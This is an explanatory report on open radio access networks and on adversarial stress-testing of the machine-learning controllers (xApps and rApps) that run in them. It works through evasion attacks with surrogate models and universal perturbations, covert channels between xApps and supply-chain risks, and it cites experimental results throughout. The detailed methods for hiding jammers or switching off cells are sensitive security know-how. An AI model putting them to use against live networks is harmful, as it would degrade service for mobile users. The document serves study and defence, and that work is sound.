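# Safety and assurance of AI agents in telecommunications networks: adversarial stress-testing of open radio access networks

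## How an open radio access network works and where learned controllers act

An open radio access network (O-RAN) is the radio part of a mobile phone network in which equipment and software from different vendors work together over open interfaces. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that five large mobile operators launched in 2018, specifies those interfaces. They let an operator add control software from companies other than the base station's maker, including software built around a machine-learning model. Such a model can read measurements from a base station and change how the station allocates radio capacity within a second, with no person approving the change, so the model's mistakes affect users directly.

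A radio access network connects phones and other devices to the operator's core network, which routes calls and data. Its base stations convert data to radio signals and back, assign frequencies to devices many times a second, and hand moving devices over from one cell to the next. For most of the history of mobile telephony, base stations were closed products. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes an older design in which the radio unit on the mast and the processing unit behind it communicated through a manufacturer's own protocol, which tied the operator to that manufacturer. Some automatic tuning existed even then, but *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator typically set the performance targets while the algorithm for meeting them ran inside the supplier's software. An open radio access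 network (O-RAN) lets the operator choose the algorithm as well.

### Three units and two controllers

O-RAN divides the base station into three units. The radio unit sends and receives radio waves and does the first stage of signal processing. The distributed unit does the heavier signal processing and runs the scheduler, which assigns radio capacity to individual devices in each time slot. The central unit manages each device's connection, including handovers. The distributed and central units can run as software on general-purpose servers, but the radio unit remains a physical device.

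Two further components supervise these units. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the European standards body's edition of the alliance's specification, calls them RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). The near-real-time RIC runs control loops of 10 ms to 1 s and hosts applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC runs loops longer than 1 s, is part of the operator's management system, and hosts applications called rApps. The base station itself handles control faster than 10 ms, such as scheduling. Researchers have proposed applications called dApps, which would run in the distributed or central unit and act in under 10 ms.

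When steering traffic between cells, for example, an rApp can use load trends across many cells to set a load-balancing policy. An xApp applies that policy to current measurements when it selects the cell that should take over a particular user. ETSI notes that such nested loops remain stable only if the slow loop runs significantly slower than the fast one.

Five interfaces connect the applications to the network:

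- E2 carries measurements from the distributed and central units to the near-real-time RIC, and control commands back.
- A1 carries policies, background information and model-management messages between the two RICs.
- O1 connects the management system to the other components for configuration, fault reports and bulk performance data.
- R1 gives rApps access to the services of the non-real-time RIC, such as registering a model.
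- Y1 lets authorised consumers read the network analytics that the near-real-time RIC produces.

An xApp can change only what the base station exposes over E2. Within that range, the near-real-time RIC may monitor a function, override it or steer it by policy. If the near-real-time RIC fails, the specification requires base stations to keep serving users, perhaps less efficiently. That requirement does not address a controller that keeps running and sends a valid but harmful command, as happens in most of the failures that concern safety researchers.

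The near-real-time RIC also provides xApps with common services. *xDevSM* (2026), which presents a framework for building xApps, lists a messaging system, tools for resolving conflicts between xApps that manage the same resources, and a database called the shared data layer. xApps exchange measurements and results through this database, subject to any access rules the operator enforces, so one model's output can become another's input. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), a widely used tutorial on the architecture, gives an example in which an rApp forecasts traffic, one xApp uses the forecast to divide capacity between services, and a second xApp uses the forecast, the division and fresh measurements to choose a scheduling method. A bad forecast would reach the second xApp both directly and through the first xApp's division of capacity.

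### Measurements, resource blocks and slices

Controllers observe the network through key performance measurements (KPMs), which the distributed and central units report. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) lists typical ones: throughput, packet loss, signal strength, the ratio of signal to interference and noise, and the share of radio capacity in use. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, note that xApps mostly work from KPMs that arrive over E2, while rApps draw on longer histories and data from across the network. The same survey describes early work on language-model agents, which would read logs and operators' instructions as well as numbers. An xApp has no independent view of the radio conditions, so it can check reported figures only against other reported figures.

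In the examples that follow, controllers most often change the allotment of physical resource blocks (PRBs), the units of radio spectrum and time that a base station assigns to users. In a 4G cell, each PRB is 180 kHz wide, so a 10 MHz channel holds 50 of them, with a margin left empty at the edges.

Operators can reserve groups of PRBs for network slices, each of which serves one kind of service or customer. *Understanding O-RAN* uses three slices, each with a different measurement that matters: throughput for video and file transfer, the number of packets delivered for small sensors, and delay for a low-latency slice that might serve vehicles or machinery. The xApp sets how many PRBs each slice receives, and the scheduler in the distributed unit decides which user within the slice gets them from one moment to the next.

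### Classifiers and reinforcement-learning policies

Learned controllers, meaning xApps or rApps whose decisions come from a trained model, fall into two main kinds.

A classifier assigns its input one of a fixed set of labels. To detect interference on a channel, for example, the model takes in a set of KPMs or an image of the radio spectrum and outputs a score for each label, say 0.93 for "interference" and 0.07 for "clear". The xApp acts on the label with the higher score. Developers train the model on examples with known labels, such as recordings they made with an interfering transmitter switched on and then off. A missed detection leaves users with corrupted transmissions, and a false alarm can make the cell switch unnecessarily to a slower, more robust way of transmitting.

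A reinforcement-learning policy chooses actions, and for these nobody has a list of right answers. How many PRBs should each slice get? The best split now depends on traffic that has yet to arrive. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, argue that the method suits network control because it learns how actions affect performance over time, without labels for the best action and without a complete mathematical model of the network. Five terms describe it:

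- The state is the information on which the controller bases a decision, here the latest KPMs for each slice.
- An action is what the controller can do, here a choice of split.
- The reward is a number that scores the result of the action.
- The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network plays this part.
- The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less.

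If rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ₊₁, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return is as large as possible. The discount factor sets how far ahead the policy looks. With a decision every 250 ms and γ = 0.9, the tenth reward after the first, 2.5 seconds later, counts for about 35% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

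A classifier's wrong answer affects only one decision, unless something acts on that answer before the next report arrives. But when a policy takes a wrong action, it always changes the network, and therefore the state from which it chooses its next action.

### One control loop in numbers

In this example, a 10 MHz cell has 50 PRBs and three slices, and sends a report over E2 every 250 ms. For simplicity, each PRB is assumed to carry 0.5 Mbit/s. The cell starts with 30 PRBs for video, 8 for sensors and 12 for the low-latency slice, and every slice has capacity to spare. Then traffic on the low-latency slice jumps from 5 to 8 Mbit/s. Its 12 PRBs carry only 6 Mbit/s, so the excess collects in a queue at the base station. By the next report, the queue holds 0.5 Mbit, and a packet that joins it waits about 83 ms.

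The xApp reads the report and sends a new split back over E2.

| Slice | Demand (Mbit/s) | PRBs before | Capacity before (Mbit/s) | PRBs after | Capacity after (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 12 | 30 | 15 | 26 | 13 |
| Sensors | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Low-latency | 8 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

The low-latency slice now drains its queue at 2 Mbit/s, so the queue is empty when the next report arrives. The other two slices still have enough capacity.

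The return expresses the same comparison as a score. Suppose the reward is minus the queue length in megabits. Under the old split, the next four reports would bring rewards of −1, −1.5, −2 and −2.5, which add up to about −5.8 when discounted at γ = 0.9. Under the new split, all four rewards are zero. This reward is too crude for real use, because a policy trained on it could give all 50 PRBs to the low-latency slice without any penalty. A workable reward must also include the video throughput and the sensor packets, and the weights the designer gives them determine which users get worse service when capacity runs short.

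Suppose the xApp wrongly cuts the low-latency slice to 8 PRBs. The queue grows by 4 Mbit/s. One second and four reports later, it holds 4.5 Mbit, and a new packet waits more than a second. By then, a remotely operated machine would have stopped or missed its commands. If the error hit the video slice instead, viewers would see the picture freeze or drop to a lower resolution. If it hit the sensor slice, readings would arrive late or not at all. Phones in the cell would still show full signal bars, because the split does not affect signal strength, so the problem would look like ordinary congestion to users and perhaps, at first, to the operator.

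Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2021) built early controllers of this type in *ColO-RAN*. They trained reinforcement-learning xApps on more than 73 hours of recorded network performance, then ran them on a network of 7 software base stations and 42 users inside Colosseum, a large radio emulator. One xApp controlled the PRBs for three slices (video, sensor and low-latency) and the scheduling method inside each.

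### Why training comes before deployment

A reinforcement-learning policy improves by trying actions and observing the rewards, and most of its early actions are poor. *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020) explains that the alliance does not allow this trial and error on a live network because models usually begin from random values, and an untrained one could make the network inefficient or even cause outages. The O-RAN specifications therefore require developers to train and validate every model offline before deployment. 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks worldwide, similarly requires models inside the base station to be trained, validated and tested before deployment (*38.300v19.3.0*).

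The operator collects data from the network, mostly over O1, and trains several candidate models. It then compares them on data not used in training, with different traffic, numbers of users and bandwidths. The operator adds models that pass to a catalogue for installation on a RIC, and redesigns or further trains those that fail. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes much the same sequence, in which rApps train models on stored data and the validated models go over A1 to the near-real-time RIC, where xApps use them. The criteria for passing depend on the task. *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022) requires a classifier to be highly accurate and a control policy to cause no outages, inefficiency or unfair treatment of subscribers.

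The rule has drawbacks because stored data cannot show how the network would have responded to actions that nobody took, and a deployed model may encounter traffic that its training data did not contain. The specifications therefore allow further training on live data, but only to refine a model already trained offline. Polese and colleagues measured the effects of this extra training and found that it adapted the model to local conditions but made service worse for a while as the model explored.

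Offline training also moves much of the risk to an earlier stage. The rule keeps random behaviour off the network, but it does not protect against a model that someone trained thoroughly on data they had tampered with. Such a model could pass validation if the tests never include the input that triggers its bad behaviour. The operator may not do the training itself. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a proposal for defending xApps against hidden behaviour, describes a growing market in pretrained policies from outside vendors and open repositories. It attributes this market to the high cost of training but does not give a figure for its size.

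### How far learned controllers are in commercial use

Open RAN equipment is in commercial service. Chih-Lin I and colleagues cite DISH, which built a new 5G network with it, and Vodafone, which added it to an existing network. They also count 21 open testing and integration centres in 2026, where vendors check that their products work together. These centres have hosted trials of RIC applications for saving energy and tuning large antenna arrays.

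There is less evidence that the controllers are in live use. According to the same article, from November 2026, RICs already host xApps and rApps "in operator labs and research testbeds". An xApp also need not contain a trained model. Early adopters aimed, among other things, to save energy through RIC control, so some live use is plausible, but it is unclear how many commercial cells use a learned controller. Lu and colleagues (August 2026) treat moving a policy from a simulator to a production network as an unsolved problem. In production, the policy must handle late and aggregated measurements and other vendors' applications acting on the same resources, and the operator needs a way to monitor it and roll it back.

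## Who can reach a controller's data, code and model

An attacker can make a learned controller misbehave by changing the measurements it reads, the code that runs it or the trained model inside it. Different people can access each of these. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, listed possible attackers and what each could reach. They note that a supplier on the list need not be malicious, because an outsider can break into the supplier's systems and tamper with its products. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* adds customers who receive data from the network. Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid, in *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (2026), give the example of a malicious mobile operator that can install xApps.

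| Attacker | Stage | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training data or finished models | Training | Training data and model | Training data, labels, training process and model |
| Application vendor | Training, onboarding | Its own application, and later whatever that application may read | Its application's code and model |
| Another application on the same RIC | Operation | Shared measurements and results that its permissions cover | Shared entries it may write, and base station settings it may control |
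| Another operator that can install xApps | Onboarding, operation | Whatever its xApps may read | Whatever its xApps may write or control |
| Data customer | Operation | Network analytics over Y1 | Nothing on the RIC directly |
| Phone or radio transmitter | Operation, and training if the operator stores the measurements | The effect of decisions on its own connection | Radio conditions, and the reports a phone sends |
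| Supplier of the RIC platform, cloud software or hardware | All | Everything that runs on its product | Everything that runs on its product |

Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, consider a malicious xApp a highly plausible attack route because it is cheap compared with fake base station units and jammers. Their example is a group of xApps that steers traffic between cells. One xApp collects measurements and stores them in the shared data layer. A second predicts the throughput a user would get in each nearby cell, a third chooses the cell, and a fourth sends the command to the base station. An attacker who can overwrite the stored measurements could move users to a worse cell without changing any of the models. However, this route is cheap only if the xApp passes the operator's checks.

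A data customer cannot write to the RIC, but the data it receives can help an attack from outside. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* cites an experiment in which an authenticated Y1 customer passed live network analytics to a jammer. The jammer adapted its transmissions to the traffic and was nearly as effective as a continuous jammer while using much less energy.

### The required checks

Working Group 11 (WG11), the O-RAN Alliance's security group, sets the security requirements. The newest version, 15.00, is among the documents in O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.01, which sets out these checks for an xApp:

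1. The vendor and the operator (or its cloud provider) both sign the software package. When the cloud platform starts the application, it verifies both signatures and checks that nobody has altered the package.
2. The xApp registers with the RIC, using a credential it received at deployment. The RIC gives it a unique identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a digital certificate that contains this identifier.
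3. Whenever the xApp uses a RIC service, each side checks the other's certificate. This is called mutual authentication.
4. The RIC decides what the xApp may do. The operator can restrict it to certain base stations and control functions, and as a guideline it should have only the permissions it needs.
5. The RIC authenticates the xApp when it registers with the shared data layer, and authorises its access to the stored data.
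6. The RIC checks that data arriving over E2 have valid values, which in practice means values within a set range, and that they do not arrive too fast. It logs any failure.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks* describes two ways to set permissions for the shared data layer. Role-based access gives every application with the same role the same rights, so all forecasting xApps might be allowed to read traffic measurements and write forecasts. Attribute-based access also depends on details such as the application's function or the circumstances of the request. rApps go through similar checks in the operator's management system.

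Later versions are stricter in places. Version 9.01 made encryption optional on R1, the interface for rApps, but a summary by O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists encryption and mutual authentication for R1. Vendors must also supply a signed list of software components with every delivery. The requirements for AI include model integrity, prevention of data poisoning (tampering with training data) and "robust AI/ML models". An operator can confirm that a model file is intact by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with the vendor's. Robustness has no comparable check because it depends on how the model responds to inputs that may never have been tested.

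### What the checks leave open

A signature shows which vendor supplied a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. If someone tampered with the vendor's training data, the vendor may unknowingly sign the corrupted model, which will then pass all the identity checks.

Ordinary code raises the same problem. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* cites a review in which the NTIA, a US government agency, acknowledges that during onboarding, operators often cannot detect dormant functions that an attacker can activate later. The paper compares RICs with phone app stores, where malicious apps reach many users despite vetting.

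Permissions can also be wider than a task requires. An xApp that only needs to read measurements may also be allowed to write them, which lets it alter the inputs of every application that uses those entries. Narrower permissions reduce this risk, but some applications have to write shared data, such as the xApp that collects measurements for traffic steering or an rApp that combines measurements for other rApps.

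Range checks catch only implausible values. In the slicing example of the previous section, a false report of an empty queue would pass the check, and the xApp could leave the low-latency slice short of capacity. The check also runs when data arrive over E2, so it misses any changes another application makes later in the shared data layer.

According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, most RIC implementations do not monitor how applications behave while they run. The 2026 requirements do include alarms for abnormal use of computing resources, and counters that help detect authentication attacks and attempts to overload the system. But an xApp that sends harmful but permitted slice allocations could avoid all of these, because it uses valid credentials and a normal amount of computing power.

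WG11 is working towards zero trust, in which a system verifies each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. In July 2026, O-RAN ALLIANCE announced that its specifications had reached the "Initial" level of a maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That rating applies to the specifications, and an operator's network may fall short of them. Earlier that year, O-RAN ALLIANCE had listed supply-chain protection among the areas that needed further specification. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) also identifies gaps in how operators procure and onboard third-party applications.

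### Flaws in real RIC software

The checks protect only networks that implement them. Much of the public evidence on implementation comes from the near-real-time RIC of the O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), an open-source project of the O-RAN Alliance and the Linux Foundation. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* cites an audit of the project's G release that found hard-coded login credentials, unvalidated inputs and insecure default settings.

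Dayaratne and colleagues describe two more flaws that other researchers found. The component that manages connections to base stations used unencrypted HTTP, which an attacker could exploit to disconnect base station units or alter commands. xApps accepted message-routing tables without checking who had sent them, so a false table could cut xApps off from one another or redirect their messages to a fake xApp.

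In *Attack Vector Evaluation and Adversary Simulation using xApps*, Dieterich (2025) built malicious xApps and installed them on the O-RAN SC software. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security funded the project. The tests exposed insecure container images (the packages in which xApps run), insufficient access control, and weaker isolation between xApps than the alliance recommends. Dieterich excluded attacks on machine-learning models, so the results show how an intruder could get in but not what the intruder could do to a learned controller.

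WG11 recommends that operators sort xApps into security zones and control communication between the zones. Balint and colleagues tested this isolation in the O-RAN SC's J release by placing two xApps in different zones and blocking direct communication between them. The xApps could still exchange information through two covert channels, or hidden routes, in the subscription manager, a service whose purpose is to handle xApps' requests for data from base stations.

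In the first channel, the sender makes a request but names the other xApp as the recipient of the reply, and hides two bytes of data in a reference number. The subscription manager never checks that the recipient made the request. In the second, the sender hides data in a list that developers use for debugging, and the receiver reads the list.

The first channel carried about 17.5 bytes per second and the second about 68 KiB per second. A model with a million four-byte parameters would take more than two and a half days to leak through the first and about a minute through the second. Doubling the message size on the second channel overloaded the RIC so badly that it could not recover.

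An operator might notice the first channel from an unusual number of failed requests in the logs, although faulty code could produce the same pattern. Anyone who reads the debugging list can see the second channel, which works only if both xApps can open that list. The researchers consider such access unlikely in a network that isolates its xApps.

Both channels let an xApp with high privileges pass confidential data to a cooperating xApp that has no right to see it. Neither channel changes a controller's decisions, but if the data include a controller's inputs and outputs, an attacker can use them to train a copy of its model and prepare misleading inputs. Running the two xApps on separate RICs would close both channels, as would the authentication and authorisation that WG11 already specifies. The flaws are therefore in the implementation, and it is unclear whether commercial RICs share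 them.

### Strong and weak attackers

Attackers who interfere with training differ greatly in what they control. A strong attacker trains the model, and so chooses the data, the rewards and when training stops. Habler and colleagues assume that outside suppliers of data or models have this full control over the training set, the training process and the model. A weak attacker can only alter data, for example through a phone that sends false reports or an xApp that writes false measurements to a database that the operator later uses to train a model.

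A strong attacker can train a hidden behaviour into the model as thoroughly as necessary, then confirm before delivery that the model still does well on ordinary tests. A weak attacker usually cannot run such tests, may not know how the developer will select and process the data, and may control only a small share of it. For example, if 50 of 10,000 phones send false reports and all phones report equally often, the false reports make up 0.5% of the records.

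Offline training makes the strong attacker more likely, mainly because it lets an operator buy a finished model. The market for pretrained policies that *ORAN-DEFEND* describes depends on models being trained separately from where they are used. If the operator trains its own models, a strong attacker has to be an employee or break into the training system.

Weak attackers have less influence under offline training, because a deployed model with fixed parameters does not learn from the false measurements it receives. Those measurements can still distort its current decisions. They can also affect later versions if the operator stores them for the next round of training or refines the model on live data. This comparison is based on who has access at each stage, and a record of real attacks could change it.

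### Whether openness helps or harms security

Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, present arguments that openness both weakens and strengthens security. Open interfaces and multiple vendors give attackers more points of entry than a closed base station has. But an operator can isolate or update one component without replacing the whole system, and can install its own attack-detection software on the RIC. Dieterich writes that in a closed network, the vendor decides how to respond to a security flaw. The Quad's *Open RAN Security Report*, by the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, also covers both potential security advantages and added challenges.

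Closed networks may have comparable weaknesses that fewer people can inspect. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks* lists several failures at telecoms companies that did not involve malicious xApps. A configuration error at Virgin Media O2 in the UK exposed the locations of devices, and a malware attack on SK Telecom in South Korea leaked 26.96 million user records. These cases show that poor access control is a problem in telecoms generally, but they are weaker evidence about closed base stations. The SK Telecom leak, for example, involved subscriber data and not radio control.

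Counting published flaws would not answer the question either. Balint and colleagues could examine the O-RAN SC software because anyone can download it. Closed software would probably have fewer published flaws even if it contained just as many.

The case for openness is weaker for learned controllers than for ordinary software. O-RAN opens the interfaces, but a vendor can still keep an xApp's code and training data secret. Even when the operator has the complete model, finding a hidden behaviour among a million parameters is much harder than finding a suspicious function in readable code.

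## Misleading a controller through the measurements it reads

An evasion attack changes the inputs of a trained model so that the model makes a wrong decision. The attacker does not alter the model or its code, so the vendor's signature stays valid. In an O-RAN, an application with write access to the shared data layer can alter measurements that are already on the RIC. The source of a measurement, such as a phone or another operator's cell, can also report a false figure.

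### How a small change reverses a decision

Developers train a classifier by minimising its loss, a number that grows as the model's score for the correct label falls. An attacker can use the same mathematics to raise the loss. For an input x with correct label y, the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss L rises or falls as each input value increases. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

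x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Other evasion methods also look for a change δ of limited size (‖δ‖ ≤ ε) that makes the model label x + δ differently from x, but they search for it in different ways. The attacker chooses ε, and a small ε makes the change harder to notice. In a targeted attack, the new label must also be the one the attacker chose.

Suppose a simple interference detector reads four KPMs, each scaled between 0 and 1. It multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to a constant of 2.4 to get z. The probability of interference is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table shows a report from a channel that has interference, before and after an attack with ε = 0.1.

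| Measurement | Weight | True value | Sign of gradient | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of signal to interference and noise | −4 | 0.40 | + | 0.50 |
| Throughput | −2 | 0.50 | + | 0.60 |
| Block error rate | +3 | 0.60 | − | 0.50 |
| Modulation and coding level | −2 | 0.40 | + | 0.50 |

The total z falls from 0.8 to −0.3, and the probability of interference from 0.69 to 0.43. The loss, here minus the logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.37 to 0.85. The xApp now treats the channel as clear. All four altered values are plausible, so a range check would accept them.

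The change in z is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. Every input adds to this sum, which helps explain why models with many inputs can be easy to fool. A colour image of the radio spectrum with 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. If each had a weight of only 0.001, an ε of 0.05 would still move z by about 2.5. For small changes, a neural network behaves much like a weighted sum. For larger changes, projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and keeps the total change within ε.

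*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported the first demonstration on an xApp. In a simulated radio network, a malicious xApp altered spectrum images in a shared database, reducing an interference classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to zero at ε = 0.04. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks with real radio transmissions. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to zero for a classifier that used spectrum images and from 97.9% to 3.7% for one that used KPMs.

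### Surrogate models and universal perturbations

Both of those experiments were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate its gradient. A vendor would normally keep the parameters secret, but another application on the RIC may be able to read the measurements that go into the model and the labels that come out. With enough of these pairs, an attacker can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. The attacker calculates a perturbation (the change δ) on the surrogate and applies it to the inputs of the real model. This black-box attack works if the two models are sensitive to similar changes, which they may not be even if they output similar labels.

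A perturbation calculated for one report may not work on the next. A universal perturbation u is a single change that works on most inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr(C(x + u) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ζ

Here C(x) is the label the model gives to x, the probability is taken over the inputs the model normally receives, and ζ is the largest share of failures the attacker will tolerate. With ζ = 0.2, u must change at least 80% of the labels. The usual algorithm starts with u = 0 and goes through a sample of inputs. Whenever the current u fails to change a label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks u back to the limit if necessary. In the targeted version, C(x + u) must equal the attacker's chosen label.

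In the four-KPM example, shifting the KPMs in the same directions lowers z by 1.1 for every report. This would hide interference whenever z started between 0 and 1.1, which is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a jammer, but it could never cause a false alarm. In a neural network, by contrast, the most effective direction differs from one input to another, so a universal perturbation is a compromise across inputs.

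### Hiding a jammer from an interference detector

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues combined surrogate models with universal perturbations to attack an xApp that detects jamming from images of the radio spectrum. They ran the attack on a small network with real transmissions and a real jammer. They trained the surrogates on the labels the xApp gave to 3,000 images, half of which contained interference.

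The experiment used five surrogate designs. One copied the xApp's design, which is the best case for an attacker. Three were well-known image classifiers (DenseNet, ResNet and MobileNet), and the last was a network with a single layer. The table gives the accuracy of the real xApp under attack. "Fresh" means a perturbation calculated for each image with the fast gradient sign method. The cloning accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the surrogate and the xApp labelled the same way.

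| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy | Perturbation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as xApp | 98.9% | Fresh | 54.8% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| | | Universal | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.9% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | Fresh | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| | | Universal | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | Fresh | 79.0% | 70.7% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
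| | | Universal | 99.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | Fresh | 96.5% | 89.9% | 63.6% | 48.9% | 38.2% |
| | | Universal | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | Fresh | 98.3% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 56.8% | 47.2% |
| | | Universal | 99.7% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 89.8% | 72.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Among the designs that differed from the xApp's own, only DenseNet produced a universal perturbation that pushed accuracy below that level, and only at ε = 0.5. Chiejina and colleagues could see changes in their spectrum images at a much smaller ε of 0.03, although nobody looks at the images in normal operation.

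Cloning accuracy predicted attack strength poorly. ResNet matched the xApp's labels far more often than MobileNet did, but its universal perturbation did less damage at ε = 0.5. Models that agree on ordinary inputs can still respond differently to unusual ones.

At equal ε, universal perturbations were weaker in every case than those computed separately for each image. They also altered the images less, because ε is only an upper limit on the change. Gajjar and colleagues therefore compared attacks with a similar average distance between the original and altered images. Across the four designs that differed from the xApp's own, universal perturbations at ε = 0.5 had an average distance of 0.152 and left the xApp with 61% accuracy. Image-specific perturbations at ε = 0.2 had a larger average distance, 0.194, but left it with 65% accuracy.

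Results varied widely around that average. With DenseNet as the surrogate, the universal perturbation was much stronger at a similar distance (37% accuracy against 66%), but it was much weaker with ResNet (76% against 50%) and also weaker when the surrogate had the xApp's own design. The advantage at equal distance therefore depends on the surrogate and may not hold for other xApps.

### Why the control deadline matters

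Speed is a stronger argument for universal perturbations. The near-real-time RIC completes each control loop within a second, so an attacker has less than a second to alter a measurement before the xApp reads it. Calculating a new perturbation for one image took about 1.4 seconds on MobileNet and 4 seconds on DenseNet, even with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step. As a result, 64.5% of the images went through unaltered with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. These shares are consistent with a new image arriving every half second. At that rate, eight images arrive in the 4 seconds needed for DenseNet, and the attacker alters only one. With a universal perturbation, the attacker calculates it in advance and only has to add it to each image.

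Gajjar and colleagues measured how the attack affected the network, using MobileNet as the surrogate. When the xApp detects the jammer, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to the conditions, which keeps errors low. With the universal perturbation, the xApp missed the jammer and the base station kept a fixed setting, so more data blocks arrived with errors and throughput fell. Fresh perturbations had an inconsistent effect because the xApp still detected the jammer in many of the unaltered images.

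Chiejina and colleagues had seen a similar effect of timing. Projected gradient descent is usually the stronger method, but on their network it reduced throughput slightly less than the fast gradient sign method. They attribute this to the extra time its five steps took, which delayed the attack's alteration of the newest data.

The deadline offers limited protection even against freshly computed perturbations, because the measured times apply only to the computers in this experiment, and faster hardware or a smaller surrogate model would shorten the calculation.

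### Switching off cells at peak hours

rApps make decisions over minutes or hours, which gives an attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a power-saving rApp, which saves electricity by switching off cells when demand is low. Each sector had one coverage cell, with a range of about 2 km, and two smaller capacity cells that added throughput. A neural network read the recent PRB use of these cells and their neighbours and chose one of six commands: switch the first capacity cell, the second or both on or off. The researchers trained and attacked it with 40 days of data from a city's mobile network.

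Some wrong commands do more harm than others, so the researchers used a targeted universal perturbation. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last column counts every wrong command, not only the one the attacker wanted.

| Surrogate | Cloning accuracy | Targeted success, ε = 0.1 | Targeted success, ε = 0.3 | Targeted success, ε = 0.5 | Any wrong command, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
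| Same design as rApp | 99.8% | 18.7% | 52.4% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 99.6% | 14.6% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet | 99.8% | 1.4% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.4% | 1.7% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| Single layer | 84.5% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Among the surrogates that differed from the rApp's own design, MobileNet worked best, with a targeted success rate of about 69% at ε = 0.5. DenseNet, the most effective of these against the xApp, was the least effective against the rApp at that ε. An attacker could not have predicted this from the cloning accuracies. DenseNet's targeted success rate also fell when ε rose from 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps because the attack cannot push a value outside its valid range.

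An ε of 0.5 is a very large change for this kind of input. If PRB use is on a scale from 0 to 1, a true figure of 90% could become 40%. An operator who compared the altered figures with throughput or the number of connected users would have a good chance of noticing. At ε = 0.1, which would be harder to spot, no surrogate except the copy of the rApp's own design reached 15%.

To measure the consequences, Gajjar and colleagues connected the rApp to an emulated network with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at peak hours. Users of those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which already had users, and downlink throughput dropped sharply.

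Universal perturbations also make it easier to attack many cells at once, because the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each input. Calculating separate perturbations for 500 inputs with projected gradient descent on DenseNet took almost 30 minutes, or 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker could alter only about 250 inputs in the 15 minutes between sets of measurements.

No one seems to have independently replicated these two attacks as of December 2026. Both attacks targeted classifiers, and Gajjar and colleagues leave reinforcement-learning controllers to future work.

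### Adversarial training and distillation

The same researchers tested two defences that change how developers train the model. Neither slows the finished model, which matters for an xApp that must respond by a deadline.

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the perturbations. For the interference xApp, Gajjar and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary images and added seven perturbed versions of each, with ε from 0.02 to 0.5, for a total of 12,000 training images.

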